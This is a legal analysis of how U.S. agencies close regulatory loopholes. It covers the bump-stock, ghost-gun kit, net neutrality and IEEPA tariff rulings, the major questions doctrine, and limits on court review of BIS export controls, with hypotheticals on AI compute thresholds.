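Justice Samuel Alito, who joined the majority, had little doubt that the Congress of 1934 would have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock, but he thought the text allowed only one reading. He added that Congress might already have amended the law if ATF had kept to its earlier view. If he was right, an agency that rereads a statute can delay an amendment, which would be more secure, by making legislators think they no longer need to act. That is plausible but hard to test,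 since Congress often fails to pass gun laws for other reasons.

### Gun-parts kits

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires firearm makers and dealers to hold licences, keep records, run background checks and mark their products with serial numbers. Under the Act, a firearm is "any weapon (including a starter gun)" that uses an explosive to fire a projectile, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. The Act also covers "the frame or receiver of any such weapon", the part that houses the firing mechanism.

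Some companies began selling kits for building a gun at home. They took the position that a kit was not a firearm, so they could sell it without a licence, a background check or a serial number. Police forces asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 of these "ghost guns" in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, almost always without success. In 2022 ATF issued a rule that covered kits a buyer could readily turn into a working gun, as well as partly complete frames and receivers.

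ATF won 7–2 in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion focused on a kit sold as "Buy Build Shoot". In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit made a pistol from it in 21 minutes with common tools. Gorsuch observed that people often call an unfinished object by the name of the finished one, as when a friend calls his unassembled IKEA purchase a table.

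He then drew on the Act's reference to starter guns. A starter gun normally fires blanks, and an amateur with a power tool needs up to an hour to make it fire bullets. Congress still listed it as a weapon, so an hour's work must count as ready conversion, and the "Buy Build Shoot" kit took less time than that to assemble.

The rule on frames and receivers was harder to defend, because the phrase "may readily be converted" does not appear in that part of the definition. Gorsuch gave the example of a plastic frame that a novice could finish in minutes by removing some tabs and drilling a few holes. He also relied on ATF's past practice, which Loper Bright allows judges to weigh. ATF had treated some unfinished frames as firearms in letters from the early 1990s, and the challengers said they did not object to that practice.

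Thomas's strongest argument in dissent was that Congress used broad wording about conversion or combinations of parts for weapons, silencers and destructive devices, but not for frames and receivers. Judges normally presume that such an omission is deliberate. He also quoted a January 2021 brief in which ATF had made the same argument, telling a court that an unfinished frame is not a firearm simply because someone could readily convert it into a frame. Gorsuch answered that ATF had always covered some unfinished frames and had changed only the evidence it used to decide which ones. That is a fair description of the letters, but the brief shows that ATF's view was less settled than the majority suggested.

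### What the ruling on kits left undecided

The makers and hobbyists who sued over the kits brought a facial challenge, attacking the rule as a whole rather than its use against a particular product. They argued that the 1968 Act covers no kits and no unfinished frames. To reject that argument, the U.S. Supreme Court needed to find only one kit and one unfinished frame that the Act covered.

The Court did not decide how complete a kit must be for the Act to cover it, a problem Gorsuch compared to taking grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap. The Court also did not decide whether ATF may consider the tools, templates and instructions that a company sells with an unfinished frame. The seller of a cruder kit can therefore still argue that the Act does not cover its product.

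Whether this test, under which one lawful application saves a rule, is right for regulations also remains unsettled. The government proposed it, the challengers did not dispute it, and the majority assumed it applied. Alito would otherwise have joined the majority, but he dissented because he was unsure the test applied. He warned that hardly any regulation is unlawful in every application, so agencies would almost always win under this test.

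Thomas illustrated the danger with an imaginary law on motorcycles and a regulation that extends it to "any motorized vehicle". The regulation would be wrong even though some motorized vehicles are motorcycles. His objection is persuasive, and an agency with a very broad rule should not assume that the next challengers will accept the test.

### Net neutrality

The dispute over net neutrality shows how courts now treat an agency that repeatedly changes its reading of a statute, though it is not a case of evasion, because broadband companies did not design their service to escape a regulation. Net neutrality rules stop internet providers from blocking websites or slowing them down. The FCC can impose these rules only if providers offer a "telecommunications service", which means carrying the user's information "without change in the form or content". It cannot impose them if providers offer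 an "information service", defined as "the offering of a capability" to store, retrieve or otherwise handle information.

In *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), a three-judge Sixth Circuit panel set aside the FCC's 2024 order classifying broadband as a telecommunications service. The judges reasoned that broadband gives customers at least the capability to retrieve information stored elsewhere, such as a film on Netflix's servers.

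The FCC objected that by this logic a telephone company also offers an information service, because callers obtain information from each other. The court answered that in the law "information" means stored data, whereas a telephone line only carries what the speakers create. This does not fully answer the objection, since a broadband line also carries what someone else has created. The court's historical argument was stronger. From 1998 until 2015, the FCC itself had said that internet access was an information service, and the judges treated that early view as especially useful evidence.

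The Sixth Circuit held that the Supreme Court's Brand X decision did not settle the new case, because Brand X upheld a 2002 FCC order and the new case concerned a different order. An agency's past win under Chevron may therefore protect only the specific action that the court upheld.

The panel's ruling on mobile broadband could matter more to agencies that regulate new technology. The law treats a mobile service as a common carrier, which can be subject to net neutrality rules, if it connects to "the public switched network", and Congress had told the FCC to define that phrase by regulation. The FCC's definition covered networks that use telephone numbers, and the agency widened it to include those that use internet addresses. Under Loper Bright, Congress can still expressly give agencies such powers, but the panel found nothing in the statute that let the FCC change the phrase's original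 meaning "to adapt to new technology".

Under this reading, the power to define has little effect. The D.C. Circuit accepted the same update in 2016, though it relied on Chevron, and another court might again be more generous. This case will not be appealed further. The full Sixth Circuit refused to rehear it in March 2025, and that August the public interest groups defending the rules decided not to go to the Supreme Court, according to Law360's *In re* case page.

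### What separates the wins from the losses

| | Bump stocks | Gun-parts kits | Broadband |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result for the agency | Lost, 6–3 | Won, 7–2 | Lost |
| Wording at the center of the case | "single function of the trigger" | "may readily be converted"; "frame or receiver" | "offering of a capability"; "the public switched network" |
| Agency's earlier position | The opposite, more than ten times | Partly the same | The opposite until 2015 and again from 2018 |
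| Role of criminal penalties | Owners risked prosecution | Sellers risked prosecution | None in the court's reasoning |

The difference in wording best explains the two gun cases. Both gun laws contain language aimed at workarounds. The 1934 Act covers a weapon that "can be readily restored" to automatic fire, as well as parts for converting a gun into a machine gun. But bump-stock makers changed how the shooter works the trigger, for which the Act had a single exact test. The kit makers relied on their product being unfinished, but the 1968 Act expressly covers some weapons that do not yet work. Whether a statute's broad language covers the feature the designer changed therefore matters more than whether the statute has broad language somewhere.

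Whether a law's words already cover a product is easier to see after a ruling than before it. Alito wrote of the 1934 Act that there was "simply no other way to read the statutory language". Sotomayor read the same words and disagreed, writing that "This is not a hard case". Predicting that the agency will win if the words already cover the product is therefore close to predicting that it will win if the judges agree with it.

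The results also match how consistent the agencies had been. ATF lost after a complete reversal and won when it could point to some continuity, and the FCC lost after going back and forth. But the majority in the bump-stock case based its decision on the text and mentioned the reversal mainly to reject ATF's argument about evasion. It might well have ruled the same way if ATF had never taken a position. The 2021 brief that Thomas quoted also shows that an agency can win despite some inconsistency.

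The laws in both gun cases carry criminal penalties, so the penalties do not distinguish the cases. Under the rule of lenity, judges resolve doubt about a criminal law in favor of the accused, but only if doubt remains after they have interpreted the text. Gorsuch found no such doubt about the kits he discussed.

Lenity did matter in an older case, *United States v. Thompson/Center Arms* (1992). The government wanted to tax a company that sold a pistol with a kit from which a buyer could make a short-barreled rifle. The company won because three justices found the statute ambiguous and applied lenity, and two more agreed with the result for a different reason. One of those two, Justice Antonin Scalia, noted that Congress had mentioned combinations of parts when defining silencers and machine guns but not rifles. The case fits the pattern on wording. It also suggests that the comparison with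 home-assembled furniture does not always work, because those first three justices considered a similar one and still found the law unclear.

Criminal penalty provisions can also limit how an agency enforces a reading that a court has upheld. Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority on kits but pointed out that a seller commits a crime under the licensing and serial-number rules only by acting "willfully", knowing that the conduct is unlawful. The background-check rules require less knowledge, so he expected the government to decline to charge people who did not know the law covered them.

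Judges gave purpose the most weight when they could tie it to the text. Alito accepted that bump stocks defeated the aim of the 1934 Act but still voted against ATF. In the kits case, Gorsuch considered the product's purpose rather than the law's. He reasoned that an unfinished object can be a "weapon" when its intended function is obvious, and noted that the name "Buy Build Shoot" made that function plain. The Sixth Circuit counted Congress's purpose against the agency because the law itself declares a policy of keeping the internet free from regulation. An agency therefore has a weak case if it argues only that a design-around defeats the point of a law.

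Three recent rulings and one older case cannot show which of these factors matters most. The two gun cases came out differently because four justices (Roberts, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh and Barrett) voted differently in them, and the form of the challenge may have influenced those justices as much as the wording did. Cargill had to show only that the law did not cover one type of device, while the challengers in the kits case had to show that it covered no kits at all. The Supreme Court also tends to take cases on which lower courts disagree, so agencies' easy wins and losses rarely reach it.

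### A training run split between two companies

Suppose a statute requires safety tests for any AI model "trained using" more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer wants a model that needs 1.2 × 10^26. It has one company train the model with 6 × 10^25 operations and a second company continue the training with another 6 × 10^25, so neither exceeds the threshold alone. The agency announces that it will add the two amounts.

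The wording favors the agency because "trained using" describes the model and does not require that one company do all the training. The companies could reply that the second company made a new model, using the old one as raw material. That would be hard to believe if the second company resumed training where the first had stopped, but more convincing if it had rebuilt much of the model for a different use. The companies would also have a stronger case if Congress had written "trained by a developer using", because the limit would then apply to each developer's work, much as the test in the 1934 Act applies to each function of the trigger.

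The agency would have a weaker case if it had earlier told companies to count only their own operations. A company that had finished its training while that guidance was in effect could also argue that it lacked fair notice of the change. If the statute carried criminal penalties, the companies would invoke the rule of lenity, but this would help them only if the judge still found "trained using" unclear.

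The agency would need to do more than argue that splitting the work defeats the law's purpose. A court following *Cargill* would not consider the statute useless, because it would still cover every large training run by a single company.

The agency's reading would also cover a small firm that takes a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations and adapts it with 10^22 more. The firm's version has been "trained using" more than the limit, although the firm did less than a hundredth of one percent of the training. In a facial challenge like the one in *VanDerStok*, the agency could defend its rule with the clear case of the two cooperating companies. But if the small firm challenged an order to test its own model, the court would have to decide whether the law covers that firm. The agency could avoid the problem by covering only companies that plan the training together, but it would then have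 to show a judge that the words "trained using" contain that restriction.

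## When does closing a loophole raise a "major question"?

An agency normally wins if its reading of a statute is the best one, but under the major questions doctrine it also needs clear authorization from Congress to exercise powers of vast economic or political significance. The doctrine can therefore stop an agency from closing a loophole even when the ordinary meaning of the statute covers the workaround. Its reach became less certain in February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs but split over whether to rely on the doctrine.

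### West Virginia v. EPA

The Supreme Court had long been reluctant to find large powers in vague laws. It first called this the major questions doctrine in West Virginia v. EPA (2022), according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). The Clean Air Act told the EPA to base limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". The EPA decided that the best system included moving electricity generation away from coal. Its plan never took effect, according to FindLaw, because the Court suspended it in 2016 and the first Trump administration repealed it in 2019. The Court nonetheless held, six to three, that the Act did not authorize the plan.

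Chief Justice Roberts wrote that courts should hesitate in extraordinary cases, which they identify by "the history and the breadth of the authority" an agency claims and by its economic and political significance (quoted in *West Virginia v. EPA*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block). A judge has more reason for doubt if the agency has found a new power in an old statute, or if Congress has repeatedly declined to pass a law granting that power. In an extraordinary case, the agency needs "something more than a merely plausible textual basis", namely clear authorization from Congress (reprinted in Barnett and Blackman, *Constitutional Law*, 2022).

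Roberts did not explain how clear is clear enough. A commentary published by the Cato Institute, *West Virginia v. EPA*, complained that he spent so much of his opinion on whether the question was major, and so little on the statute, that lower courts got little guidance. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has since drawn four factors from the Court's cases:

- **Is the power new?** The federal workplace safety agency relied on a law about "safe and healthful working conditions" to require Covid vaccination or testing for 84 million workers. It had never issued a public health rule of that kind in its half century of existence.
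- **How has the government read the statute before?** The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) repeatedly said that it had no power over tobacco products, then tried to regulate them.
- **Does the action fit the agency's expertise?** The Centers for Disease Control, a public health agency, tried to halt evictions.
- **How direct is the wording?** The FCC relied on a power to "modify" filing requirements to end the regulation of telephone companies' rates.

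The agencies lost all four of those cases. None of the agencies was responding to a workaround, so we can only infer how the doctrine applies to loopholes.

### Clear authorization and the best reading

Kavanaugh wrote that the major questions doctrine makes a difference only where the agency's reading of the statute would ordinarily prevail. If the statute doesn't cover the action at all, the agency loses even without the doctrine.

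Congress defined a drug to include articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Nicotine fits that description, yet in 2000 the Supreme Court held that the FDA could not regulate tobacco as customarily sold. Justice Gorsuch cites the case as proof that the major questions doctrine does more than help judges find a statute's ordinary meaning. He calls the doctrine a "dice-loading" rule that protects Congress's lawmaking power from officials who exploit loose wording.

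Justice Barrett sees the major questions doctrine as part of finding the best reading of a statute. She imagines a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and says "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes the children to an amusement park and stays overnight with them in a hotel. Barrett thinks most people would understand that the instruction did not cover this trip, even though it was fun. Similarly, she argues, a reasonable reader expects Congress to make the biggest policy decisions itself. Justice Gorsuch replies that the example works only because the babysitter is acting for someone else, and people expect clear permission before an agent does something extraordinary.

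The disagreement between Barrett and Gorsuch could decide a close case. Suppose a judge considers everything, including how Congress usually delegates power, and finds the agency's reading somewhat more natural than the company's. The agency wins under Barrett's approach, but if the question is major it loses under Gorsuch's, which requires clear authorization from Congress.

Gorsuch also notes that the major questions doctrine resolves doubt against the agency, the opposite of what Chevron did. An agency that relies on an ambiguous statute has therefore lost more since 2024 if its action is major than if it is routine.

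### The tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) gives the President powers over foreign property and trade once he declares an emergency over a foreign threat. These include the power to "regulate" the "importation" of goods. In 2025 President Trump relied on those two words to impose tariffs of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican goods, at least 10% on imports from all trading partners and, for a time, 145% on most Chinese goods. Small businesses and twelve states sued. On 20 February 2026, six Supreme Court justices held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

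The part of Roberts's opinion that all six joined is an ordinary reading of the statute. IEEPA lists nine verbs, such as "block", "regulate" and "prohibit", but does not mention tariffs or duties. Many other statutes give officials the power to regulate, but the government could not name one in which that power included taxation. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, may regulate the trading of shares but may not tax it. The same clause of IEEPA covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax.

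Justice Kagan added that the clause pairs nine verbs with eleven kinds of transaction, which makes 99 possible powers, and that none of the 98 not in dispute raises revenue. No earlier President had used IEEPA to impose a tariff.

Kavanaugh, dissenting with Justices Thomas and Alito, found it absurd that the President could ban every import from China but not charge a $1 tariff on one. The majority answered that tariffs differ from IEEPA's other powers "in kind, not degree", because they raise revenue. History also supported Kavanaugh. President Nixon imposed a 10% tariff in 1971, and an appeals court upheld it under the same words in an earlier statute. Congress reused those words in IEEPA two years after the ruling. The majority thought a single ruling by a specialized court did not show that the words had a settled meaning.

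This part of the ruling is fairly reassuring for export controls, because a ban or a licence requirement controls a transaction, like the actions IEEPA lists, and does not raise revenue. An agency that charged exporters a share of their sales in return for a licence would be more open to legal challenge, under both the majority's reasoning and the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

Only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine. Roberts stressed that the power to tax belongs to Congress and that the sums were enormous. The government had cited projections that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion, while the student-loan program that the Court struck down in 2023 would have cancelled $430 billion of debt. Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, saw no need for the doctrine because the tariffs failed under ordinary statutory interpretation. Jackson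 added in her own opinion that committee reports from 1941 and 1977 showed that Congress meant to let the President freeze and control foreign property. Roberts's discussion of the doctrine is not binding because a majority did not join it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026).

### Emergencies and foreign affairs

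The government argued that Congress writes emergency laws broadly on purpose, so courts should not demand special clarity in them. Roberts rejected this argument, as the Court had in the student-loan case. He pointed out that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including the first, declared over the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. Gorsuch worried that a future President could declare an emergency over climate change and put tariffs on gasoline cars.

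Kagan raised a similar concern through ordinary interpretation. Other tariff laws cap the rate, limit the duration or require an investigation, and if IEEPA authorized tariffs, a President could escape those limits by identifying a foreign threat. Kavanaugh replied that Congress kept IEEPA's broad wording even while cutting back presidential power in the 1970s, so it must have wanted the President to have flexible tools. This is a good reason to read IEEPA broadly, but it does not establish that taxation was one of those tools.

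The justices' views on foreign affairs matter more for chip controls. Roberts refused to exempt tariffs from the doctrine because the President has no peacetime power of his own to impose them. He accepted that Congress may want to give the President wide discretion in other foreign or security matters, and left open how the doctrine applies to "other powers that implicate foreign affairs".

Gorsuch would decide whether the major questions doctrine applies by asking who holds the power under the Constitution. In his view, the doctrine does not apply when the President uses only his own powers, and it may have less force where his powers overlap with those of Congress, as they do over the armed forces. Export controls are hard to classify this way because they serve national security, but Congress holds the power to regulate foreign commerce, and BIS acts under a statute.

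Kavanaugh argued that the Court had never applied the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute and should not start. He cited *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Court let the President suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran although no statute specifically authorized it. Gorsuch answered that the Court had relied partly on the President's own power to make agreements with other countries in that case. Kavanaugh thought a test based on "independent" presidential powers would be chaotic because nobody agrees on what those powers are.

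Thomas went further than the other dissenters. He argued that the Constitution lets Congress entirely hand over most of its powers over foreign commerce, citing early laws that did so. A 1794 law let President Washington stop all ships from leaving American ports when he thought public safety required it, and a 1795 law let the President permit arms exports that Congress had otherwise banned. Gorsuch objected that the Constitution gives Congress "all" the legislative powers it grants, and doesn't set aside any that Congress may give away. Barrett and Jackson did not discuss a foreign affairs exception in their separate opinions, though Barrett joined the section in which Roberts rejected one for tariffs.

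Kavanaugh noted in a footnote that three justices do not accept the major questions doctrine at all and three others would not apply it to foreign affairs, so six would apparently not use it in a foreign affairs case. He asked whether Roberts's approach was "a ticket good for one day and one train only". His count is correct but gives an agency limited reassurance, because Kagan's group voted against the tariffs without using the doctrine.

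### Did the tariff ruling weaken the doctrine?

The law professor Ronald Levin concludes in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, published in The Regulatory Review, that the doctrine may matter less than it once seemed to. Nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests that he would have decided the case differently without it. Barrett now describes the doctrine as ordinary interpretation, which in Levin's view makes her support "nominal at best".

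Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) says that companies can now invoke the major questions doctrine against sanctions, trade controls and export restrictions. Companies can make that argument, but the paper describes Roberts's rejection of an emergency exception as a holding when only three justices joined it. The same is true of what he wrote about foreign affairs.

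Levin's conclusion is more convincing for foreign affairs than for domestic regulation. Kavanaugh called himself a strong proponent of the major questions doctrine, and Thomas and Alito joined his opinion. With Roberts and Gorsuch, that makes five justices who still accept the clear-authorization requirement in domestic cases, even without Barrett. A domestic AI regulator should therefore worry about the doctrine more than BIS does.

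### Three ways of closing an AI loophole

The risk to an agency depends on how far its response departs from what it already does.

| | Adjusting a chip threshold | Controlling rented computing | Licensing AI models under a general safety law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the power new? | No | Arguably | Yes |
| Does it fit the agency's usual work? | Yes | Yes, for its purpose, but less clearly for its method | Partly |
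| Is it a foreign affairs matter? | Yes | Yes | Mostly not |
| Risk from the doctrine | Low | Moderate | High |

An exporter's best argument against a change to a chip threshold is that a series of such changes can add up to a new power. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court rejected a reading of the Clean Air Act that would have extended permit requirements to millions of small sources, including shops, schools and churches. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lowered its chip thresholds until they covered ordinary laptops, an exporter could say that the agency had moved from controlling military technology to regulating the consumer electronics trade.

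BIS could answer that it has always set technical limits for controlled goods and that Congress told it to do so. It could also cite *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), in which the Court upheld a Covid vaccination rule for millions of health workers. The law did not mention vaccines, but the agency regularly set safety conditions for hospitals, so the rule's large effect was not enough to defeat it. Even Gorsuch wrote with some approval of an old law that let the President ban arms sales to two countries at war, because it covered one class of goods and specific destinations. For thresholds near those of 2022 and 2023, BIS has the much stronger argument.

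The remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers chips in data centers that supply computing power to companies headquartered in China and other listed places. A cloud provider could argue that its customer never receives a chip, so BIS has turned a power over goods into a power over a service industry, and that this kind of expansion triggers the major questions doctrine. The provider could add that Congress has considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would cover remote access expressly.

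BIS could reply that it is still regulating chips, which are goods, and that keeping advanced computing from foreign militaries is central to its job. Its statute, ECRA, dates from 2018, so BIS would not be claiming a forgotten power in a decades-old law. The case also concerns foreign affairs, where by Kavanaugh's count six justices would not apply the doctrine. With those votes, BIS would probably not need to show especially clear authorization from Congress. It would still face the harder task of showing that its reading of ECRA is the best one.

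Suppose a 1970s law tells an agency to protect the public from "unreasonable risks" in products. The agency requires safety tests for finished AI products, but developers avoid the tests by calling each release a research preview. The agency then requires a licence to release any frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time.

A developer would have a strong case, because the agency would be claiming control over who may enter a very large industry after decades of never licensing a product. Requiring permission before a release also differs from acting against a product that has proved dangerous. And "unreasonable risks" is no more specific than "safe and healthful working conditions," the language that failed to support the workplace vaccine rule.

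The agency's best reply is that its failure to license frontier models in the 1970s means little, because no agency could have done so then. Presidents' failure to use IEEPA to impose tariffs was revealing because they had wanted tariffs throughout the law's existence and had used other laws to impose them. The agency could also argue that judging whether products are safe is its ordinary work, as setting conditions for hospitals was in *Biden v. Missouri*. These arguments might persuade Kagan's group but would probably not win a majority.

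Calling the licence a national security measure would not necessarily exempt it from the major questions doctrine. Kavanaugh's exception covers statutes that directly concern foreign affairs, and a general product law does not. Gorsuch noted that climate change and Covid were global problems too, yet the Court applied the doctrine to rules about both.

The agency would be safer if it extended its existing tests to research previews. That would close the loophole without a new licensing power, although the agency would still have to show that a preview is a "product".

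### What an unpassed bill shows

Companies often argue that an agency lacks a power because Congress has considered a bill to grant it. The argument has some support in *West Virginia v. EPA*, where the Court treated Congress's repeated refusal to enact similar programs as a reason to doubt the EPA's authority. An agency that adopts a policy Congress has debated and rejected several times appears to be bypassing Congress.

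A bill's failure to pass is weak evidence of what an older statute means. Bills fail because of crowded schedules, disputes over unrelated clauses or the threat of a veto. Some legislators may vote against a bill because they think the agency already has the power it would grant. Under Loper Bright, a statute also keeps the meaning it had when Congress passed it, and a later Congress cannot change that meaning by failing to act.

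In the tariff case, the government argued that Congress knew about the ruling on Nixon's tariffs when it reused the same words in IEEPA. The Supreme Court refused to infer that Congress had adopted that ruling, because the meaning was not "well-settled". Judges should be even more cautious about drawing such an inference from a bill that Congress did not pass than from a law it enacted.

Congress's failure to overturn an agency's rule is weak evidence that the rule is lawful. Justice Gorsuch pointed out that a President who wants to keep a power can veto a bill that would take it away, so Congress may need a two-thirds majority in both houses to enact the bill.

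A pending bill shows even less about an agency's authority than a rejected one. Its sponsors may think the agency has no authority, or they may want to protect existing authority from a lawsuit. A bill that "clarifies" a power fits the second explanation better than one that "establishes" it, though drafters do not always choose such words carefully.

An agency's statements to Congress about a bill can be better evidence of its existing power than the bill itself. If BIS officials testified that they could not control remote access without a new law, a cloud provider would quote them in court, much as tobacco companies benefited from the FDA's old statements that it had no power over their products. An agency that believes it already has the power, but wants a new law for greater certainty, should say so.

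## Can anyone challenge an export-control rule in court?

Most businesses that object to a federal regulation sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), but the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) bars such suits over nearly everything the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does under that law. A company that objects to a chip rule can still claim that BIS acted wholly outside its powers or violated the Constitution, or it can wait and defend itself if the government brings a case against it.

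### What Congress switched off

A single sentence in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* exempts what BIS does under ECRA from most of the APA, namely section 551, sections 553 to 559 and sections 701 to 706 of title 5.

Section 553 requires notice, comment and a 30-day wait before a rule takes effect. Sections 554 to 558 cover formal hearings, licences and sanctions. Sections 701 to 706 let people sue an agency that has harmed them, and let courts strike down rules that are arbitrary or go beyond the statute. The list omits section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, so anyone can still ask BIS for records, although ECRA keeps much of what the agency collects confidential.

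BIS may still invite comments, as it did in 2018 when it prepared to take over export controls on many civilian guns from the State Department. *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (Nelson, 2021), an appeals court opinion, recounts that commenters feared the move would free the computer files used to make 3D-printed guns. BIS had planned to rely on its existing regulations, but it added a clause that kept the files under control even if someone posted them online. A trial judge faulted BIS for not letting the public comment on the clause. The appeals court held that he had no power to review it, so BIS did not have to start again to close the possible loophole that commenters had exposed.

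Instead of public comment, ECRA requires the President to notify two congressional committees in advance of any proposed amendment to the EAR and explain the reasons. A company probably could not enforce this duty. Nelson quoted an earlier ruling that called such reporting requirements a "management tool" that Congress uses for its own purposes.

The exemption covers only what BIS does under ECRA. BIS also makes some rules, such as its 2025 restrictions on Chinese software in connected cars, under IEEPA, the law at issue in the tariff case. A company can challenge those rules under the APA, so BIS has a good reason to base a new chip rule on ECRA if it can.

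### Does Loper Bright apply to BIS?

Loper Bright rests on section 706 of the APA, but ECRA exempts export controls from that section. The government can therefore argue that the duty to find a statute's best reading does not apply when someone challenges BIS.

The opposing argument is that judges had this duty before the APA existed. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, notes that Chief Justice Roberts also relied on Marbury v. Madison (1803), which made it the job of courts to say what the law is. Roberts described section 706 as recording a principle that judges had followed since Marbury. If Congress only recorded the principle in 1946, exempting one agency from section 706 did not abolish the principle.

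That argument is persuasive, but it gives a company limited help. Even when a judge interprets ECRA for herself, the question she must answer depends on the type of lawsuit. In an ordinary APA case, she asks whether the agency's reading is the best one, but without the APA, she asks whether BIS did something that ECRA clearly forbids. She could therefore conclude that the company reads the statute better than BIS does and still have to rule for BIS.

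BIS may therefore have more freedom to choose between readings of ECRA today than most agencies had under Chevron.

### Ultra vires review

In an ultra vires suit, a company asks a court to stop an agency from acting wholly outside its powers. Such suits are older than the APA. The leading case is *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958). A labor board had put professional employees into a bargaining unit with other workers without first holding the vote the law required. Congress had provided no way to appeal the decision, but the Supreme Court let the employees sue because the board had violated a specific prohibition.

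FedEx brought such a challenge against BIS. In 2011 BIS accused the company of six violations for carrying goods to Syria, the United Arab Emirates and China without the required licences. In 2017 it alleged 53 more, over aircraft parts and equipment sent to a French company and a Pakistani nuclear institute on the Entity List. BIS said FedEx's software flagged a package only if the recipient's name exactly matched one on the list, even when the address was nearly identical. FedEx settled the first case for $370,000 and the second for $500,000.

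FedEx then sued, arguing that BIS could not punish a carrier that did not know a shipment was illegal. In *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce*, the trial judge (Bates, 2020) thought that FedEx's claim that BIS's controls went further than national security required might raise a "political question", which the Constitution leaves to Congress or the President. FedEx then shifted its argument to the wording of ECRA's penalties section, which a court could interpret. A chipmaker that sues would likewise do better to point to a limit in ECRA's text than to argue that a control is unnecessary.

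FedEx lost before Judge Bates and on appeal. In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*, Millett (2022), writing for the D.C. Circuit, rejected FedEx's argument that courts should review BIS about as strictly as they reviewed other agencies under Chevron. Such review would have restored the lawsuit that Congress had taken away. To win an ultra vires case, a challenger must show that the agency's reading was "utterly unreasonable", not just legally mistaken.

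Millett gave three reasons why BIS's reading passed that test. First, ECRA requires willfulness for crimes but mentions no state of mind for civil penalties, and Congress had kept in force a regulation that BIS had long applied without requiring knowledge. Second, the D.C. Circuit had approved a similar reading in 1993. Third, courts owe the executive branch special deference on national security. The first reason is the strongest and would probably have been enough for BIS to win.

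The ruling helps BIS against covert evasion. If a smuggler deceives a carrier by slightly altering a listed buyer's name, BIS can still fine the carrier without proving that it knew who the buyer was. Carriers therefore have a reason to buy better screening software.

Eleven days later the same court ruled against Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang. BIS had put the company on the Entity List in 2020 over alleged forced labor, which the company denied. ECRA requires BIS to list foreign parties that threaten the United States, under a policy that covers weapons, terrorism, hostile military programs and critical infrastructure. Changji argued that BIS could not list a company for human rights abuses because the statute mentions human rights elsewhere, not in that policy.

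Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, answered that ECRA also lets BIS "undertake any other action as is necessary to carry out this subchapter", unless another law forbids it. Protecting human rights is one of ECRA's stated purposes, and nothing in the statute prohibits a listing for that purpose. Changji relied on the usual rules of interpretation, including the rule that a specific provision limits a general one. Katsas replied that these rules can settle a close case but cannot create the "clear and mandatory" prohibition that an ultra vires claim requires.

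Changji also cited a pending bill that would have added human rights abuses to the policy on listing. Katsas noted that a bill can be useful even if BIS can already list companies for such abuses, because it would end the dispute. He doubted that a company can use an ultra vires suit to enforce BIS's own regulations. He also refused to examine the evidence of forced labor.

A company could still win if BIS broke a direct command in the statute. Under ECRA, BIS may impose a civil penalty "only after notice and opportunity for an agency hearing", so a company fined without being offered a hearing would have a strong ultra vires claim. A claim that chip controls should not cover cloud services is much weaker, because ECRA doesn't clearly forbid BIS from covering them.

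The Supreme Court narrowed this kind of suit further in Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas (2025). Texas and a landowner wanted to overturn a licence to store spent nuclear fuel in west Texas. They had not become parties to the commission's licensing proceeding, so the ordinary review statute did not let them sue. The Court refused, six to three, to let them use ultra vires review instead. It treated their claim as a normal argument about statutory authority, relabelled as ultra vires. It also said that such review is unavailable if a statute offers an adequate alternative or rules out every other kind of review.

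A company suing BIS can distinguish that case, because ECRA gives it no other way to challenge a rule. But the government could now argue that ECRA rules out every kind of review. It argued in Bates's court that ECRA barred the suit, but by the appeal it had accepted that ECRA does not expressly do so, so the D.C. Circuit never had to resolve a serious dispute on the point.

### The Ninth Circuit's broader bar

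The Ninth Circuit, which covers the West Coast and therefore many American chip designers, has used broader language about the exemption. In the 3D-printed gun case, 22 states and the District of Columbia sued both the State Department and BIS under the APA. The trial judge thought he could review BIS's rule because the two agencies had issued their rules together. On appeal, Judge Nelson disagreed, reasoning that BIS could have acted only under ECRA.

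He added that Congress had made BIS's functions under ECRA "in effect, judicially unreviewable". Nobody can sue the federal government without its consent, which it normally gives through section 702 of the APA. ECRA exempts those functions from section 702, so the government keeps its immunity.

This conflict with the D.C. Circuit's approach is limited, because the states had made only APA claims and the Ninth Circuit did not need to decide whether an ultra vires claim would survive. Under an old theory, an official who acts without legal authority is not acting for the government and cannot use its immunity. A company could rely on that theory in the Ninth Circuit, but Nelson's wording would make the case harder, so a company with a choice of courts would do better to sue in Washington, D.C.

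Judge Robert Whaley dissented, objecting that the new system would escape proper oversight. The states had sued because they thought moving the gun files to BIS would weaken controls. ECRA's exemption therefore also protects BIS when it loosens a rule. A state or advocacy group that thinks a chip rule leaves a loophole cannot use the APA to make BIS close it.

### Constitutional claims

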